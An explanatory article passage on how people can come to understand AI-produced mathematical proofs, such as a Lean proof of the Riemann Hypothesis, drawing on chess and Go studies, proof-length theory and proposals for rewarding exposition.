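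Radziwiłł's half-page version of a 49-page argument is, by his own figure, about a hundred times shorter. He was unusually well placed to write it because the work used techniques that he and Alexander Dunn had developed earlier. The half page may give a specialist everything new in the argument, but anyone else would probably find it harder to read than the 49 pages. The full hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, implies the weaker theorem, but for now people may learn more from the weaker theorem because somebody can explain it.

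People began shortening and explaining the Riemann proof within days. McBurnett lists most of these efforts, nearly all of which relied on AI.

| Version of the Riemann proof | Size | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code, by Alpöge and Claude | 17.4 million lines | 20 November |
| Exposition that Michael Rubinstein had three AI systems write, second version | 265 pages | 22 November |
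| Shorter Lean code, by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude | about 300,000 lines | by 30 November |
| Shorter Lean code, by an unnamed team | about 76,000 lines | late November |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages | by 30 November |
| Account by Jimmie Adriazola, with Claude drafting | 73 pages | by 30 November |

Datta (2026) gives the figure of 76,000 lines in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* but doesn't name the team. McBurnett's list includes no version of that size, so the figure is less certain than the others.

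### Shorter and understood

Sernau's code is about 58 times shorter than the original, but that ratio doesn't measure how much better anyone understands the proof. Deleting duplicate lemmas or replacing a long calculation with a library theorem shortens the code, and an AI system can do both without any person following the argument. Alpöge had already said that his code was full of garbage, so part of the reduction just reflects waste in the original.

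Short proofs can be opaque too, like McKay's proof of Cauchy's theorem or the induction proof of the formula for the sum from 1 to n. A good explanation is sometimes longer than the proof, because it includes examples, failed attempts and reasons for each step.

The written accounts come closer to what mathematicians want, but they have gaps. According to Superinteressante, a central step in Rubinstein's exposition depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Adriazola states precisely which steps he takes on trust, so readers can see which branches of the proof's plan they would still have to work out. But an AI system wrote or drafted both texts, so they don't show that a person has understood the argument. At about the same time, James Maynard still thought that no human fully understood it.

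### What chess and Go players learned from machines

Chess provides more direct evidence that people can learn from a machine that has gone beyond them. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas inside the program that human players didn't have. Their method has three steps:

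1. AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many lines of play. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity along the line it chose and along lines it rejected. They then searched for a weighted sum of a few of the network's units that stays higher along the chosen line (or lower, if the plan is to avoid something). Each such sum is a candidate concept.
2. They found positions that illustrate the concept, trained another AI system on them, and kept the concept only if that system got better at similar positions.
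3. They discarded concepts that human games already seemed to contain, by comparing the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on games between people.

The remaining concepts have no names. The researchers describe one very roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but say that labels tend to oversimplify, so they taught the concepts by example. Four of the world's best players (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) first solved a set of puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

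*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, reports that all four players improved. Its percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. One player went from 0 correct answers to 5, another from 4 to 7, another from 3 to 5, and the fourth from 6 to 7. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

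The players' comments suggest that they learned reasons as well as moves. In one position, the natural move is to put a bishop on a good square immediately. AlphaZero first puts it somewhere else, which tempts the opponent to chase it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the good square. The pawn move weakens the opponent's position. One grandmaster had chosen the direct move, but after seeing AlphaZero's line, explained what the detour achieves. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from none out of four to two out of four.

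The study is small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who tried the second set of puzzles without the lesson. The players may have improved because the new puzzles were easier or because they had got used to the format. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, which may have rewarded players for guessing what a computer would do. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle on the same concept afterwards. The study also excluded concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, so the results show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, not that they can learn most of them.

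The history of Go suggests that people can also learn from a machine without such a method. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Scientific American, Minkyu Shin and his colleagues found that the quality of human players' decisions had been roughly flat for the previous 66 years and began to rise after 2016 and 2017. People also started playing new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves contributed less to good decisions on average than familiar ones, but afterwards they contributed more.

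Some of this improvement may be imitation. A player who memorises a program's opening moves will score well as long as the opponent also plays the program's moves. But a whole game of Go is hard to memorise, so players who make better choices in unfamiliar positions have probably learned something general. They may still be unable to beat the programs consistently. People can learn one idea after another from a machine and never catch up with it, in which case the delay continues for the field as a whole even though it ends for each idea.

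### Theorems with enormous proofs

Some theorems have only proofs that are too long for anyone to read, at least in a given formal system. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that a stronger system can shorten some proofs by an enormous factor. For a system S, the sentence "This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols" gives an idea of how this happens.

If the sentence had a proof that short, it would be false, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only truths, the sentence has no short proof and is true. S can still prove it, because there are only finitely many strings of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and a proof in S can check each one and show that it isn't a proof of the sentence. Nobody could write this proof down, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

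Yet a few lines were enough to show why the sentence is true. Those lines relied on the assumption that S proves only truths, which S can't prove about itself. Adding this assumption to S gives a stronger system, in which the sentence has a short proof.

The example is artificial, but a more general argument shows that some short theorems have only long proofs. Suppose that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. A computer could then find out whether any given statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. No program can do this, because such a program could also be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. The same reasoning rules out any other limit that a computer could work out from n.

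Yu and Jia think it plausible that AI systems are already producing proofs that hardly anyone could compress. The Riemann proof doesn't support this, since people and AI systems shortened it 58-fold in ten days. A better candidate is the proof for a problem about colouring the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. In 2016 researchers used a computer to prove that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. People know how the search worked, but nobody knows why the colouring fails at 7,825, and there may be no reason beyond the fact that every case fails.

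Nobody knows how many of the theorems mathematicians care about are like this. The length of a formal proof is a poor guide, because people don't read proofs one inference at a time. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture expands to hundreds of millions of elementary steps in a proof assistant. At a thousand steps an hour, reading 300 million steps full-time would take 150 years, but the argument he wrote for people fills a few hundred pages. Under Gödel's result, a proof may also be hopelessly long in one system because that system lacks an assumption that would make the theorem easy to prove. A person who found that assumption and had good reason to believe it could understand the theorem after all.

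### An axiom of human understandability

Yu and Jia's proposal that proofs come in versions for different verifiers takes the form of a principle they call the Human Understandability meta-axiom. It is a "meta-axiom" because it is about proofs, whereas ordinary axioms are about things such as numbers and sets. Each verifier a, which may be a person or a program, has a budget β(a) of time or effort and a tolerance δ(a) for lost meaning. The principle states that for every proof P and every verifier a there is a version P′ that a accepts, with

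cost(P′) ≤ β(a) and D(P, P′) ≤ δ(a),

where D measures how far the meaning of P′ departs from that of P. For example, a kernel might have two days of computing time and no tolerance for omissions, while a mathematician with a free afternoon might accept an outline that leaves out nearly all the details. If the software changes, someone has to be able to produce acceptable versions again.

This is an attractive description of what good expositors already do, but it has several weak points. D still has no standard measure, and the Riemann expositions show why one would be hard to find. The 13 unproved hypotheses in Rubinstein's text matter little to a reader who wants to learn the strategy, but a great deal to one who wants to be sure the theorem is true.

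The reader also sets the tolerance. If a reader tolerates any loss of meaning, the one-line version "the theorem is true" satisfies the formula. If the tolerance is strict and the budget is small, there may be no acceptable version. The formula requires only that the verifier accept the version, which people often do without understanding it.

Calling the principle an axiom doesn't guarantee that readable versions exist. Yu and Jia concede that some proofs may have none, and that mathematics would then split into a part humans can understand and a part they can't. They also say that ordinary mathematics would be just as consistent if the principle were false. It therefore seems better to treat the principle as a standard that journals could adopt by asking authors for versions suited to different readers. Yu and Jia worry that even then only people with powerful computers could get the most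 faithful versions.

### Good explanations and convincing ones

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, hopes that AI systems will become better than people at interpreting and explaining proofs as well as at finding them. Head Topics reports that language models have patiently explained things to him that he didn't know, even in his own field, and that he thinks they could break down a complicated new proof in the same way. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) similarly suggests that when the author of an ordinary paper writes "the proof is left to the reader", the reader could ask a language model for the missing steps, in a form that both people and computers can check.

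Bryce Kerr, a mathematician at the University of New South Wales, first asks an AI system for the new ideas and the overall picture of an AI-written paper, then tries to fill in the details himself instead of reading the paper directly, according to Superinteressante. Superinteressante contrasts this with Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine, who tried in August to read a paper by Claude on a problem related to the Riemann Hypothesis and gave up after two hours.

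Kerr's second step matters because a clear explanation can make people think they understand more than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI may produce more while understanding less. These scientists may fall under three illusions, which are that they understand a subject more deeply than they do, that they are exploring every hypothesis rather than only those that suit AI tools, and that the tools have no point of view.

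The first illusion matters most for proofs, and psychologists had studied it long before language models. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how each one works. In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented natural phenomena. People thought they understood a phenomenon better if they were told that scientists had explained it, even though they hadn't heard the explanation. Someone who knows that Claude can explain the Riemann proof might make the same mistake.

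Tao worries that AI systems can also write too smoothly. People writing up a proof usually leave traces of the parts that gave them trouble, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, and these show readers where to slow down. If a system removes them, the result may be "easy to read and hard to learn from". As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he says that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

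But difficulty can't be good in itself, since Lamzouri's two hours were not well spent. Most people have also had a teacher who made a hard idea easy without leaving anything out. Brown's hope could be right for a reader who works out the next step before asking for it, and Messeri and Crockett's warning could be right for another who just accepts each step of the same explanation. The experiment with Turkish school pupils showed how much this difference matters, because the ordinary chatbot did harm and the one that gave hints did not.

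### How to test whether understanding has been passed on

Asking readers whether an explanation helped won't distinguish these cases. The chess study suggests a better test, because it gave the players new positions to solve. For a proof, it could work like this:

1. Recruit mathematicians who know the general area but not the proof, and ask them about altered versions of the theorem. Does it still hold without a certain assumption? If not, which step fails?
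2. Assign half of them at random to study an AI system's explanation and question the system about it. Give the others the same amount of time with a well-written summary that leaves out the main idea.
3. Take the AI away and ask both groups about alterations that neither the explanation nor the summary discusses. Include a version of the argument with a mistake planted in it.
4. Ask everyone how well they think they understand the proof, and compare their answers with their scores.

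If both groups feel equally confident but only the first does better on the new questions, the first group has gained some understanding from the explanation. If confidence rises but scores don't, the explanation was only a fluent summary. The test also has to rule out lucky guesses. Someone guessing on 12 yes-or-no questions has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 10 right.

The hardest part is marking the answers when no human expert understands the proof. Proof assistants can help by checking predictions that readers made before anyone had settled the question. Anyone who has read a summary of the Riemann proof can repeat that the chain has √X theta lifts, but it is much harder to say what the argument would still prove if the chain were half as long. If a reader answers this with reasons, and somebody later proves the answer in Lean, the reader can't simply have remembered it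 from the summary.

The readers could then teach the proof to colleagues without AI, and the colleagues could take the same test. This would show whether people can pass the understanding on by themselves. It would take a lot of experts' time, and for some theorems there may be only a handful of suitable people in the world, though four grandmasters were enough to learn something about AlphaZero.

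### Rewarding people who explain

Few mathematicians will spend months on this work if their careers depend on proving new theorems. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to find a proof and more for digesting it, which he takes to include explaining, refereeing and publishing it. He also thinks journals should reject results that their authors can't explain.

His main argument is that universities, journals and prizes developed when proofs were scarce, but AI is making proofs abundant. Suppose that machines prove ten important theorems a year and people can digest four. After ten years, people will have digested forty of the hundred theorems. If they take them in order, they will reach the hundredth in year 25, fifteen years after its proof appeared. People can understand each theorem, but the wait will keep getting longer unless more people work on digesting them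 or people get faster at it.

Tao considers the last stage, when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and enters the textbooks, the most valuable. Many applications become possible only after it. AI systems also benefit, because they learn partly from the textbooks and theories that people have rebuilt over centuries. The Indian Express reports that in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but aren't the destination. He thinks failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and said further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone would be harmful to mathematics.

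In a passage McBurnett quotes, Etingof and Gerovitch imagine a city that uses gold as money until strangers arrive who can make as much gold as they like. Gold then stops being worth fighting over. They expect proofs to lose their value as a currency in the same way.

One objection is that AI systems may soon write explanations just as easily. If so, paying people by the page for expositions would lead to a flood of them. Tao warns that any measure, including exposition, stops working well once people aim at it. He thinks acceptance by other mathematicians is harder to manufacture, because authors and their tools can't produce it on their own. Rewards could also depend on what readers can do after studying an explanation, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

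Someone also has to pay experts to read the proofs. Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi told The Indian Express that it is wrong to give the community a flood of unverified proofs and expect researchers to check them for free. Companies can do some of this work themselves. In August, Claude raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on Riemann's line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, and Anthropic had two of its mathematicians study the proof and write a concise note for experts. Doing the same for OpenAI's 372 families of results would take far more people, and most of those who could do it have their own research to do.
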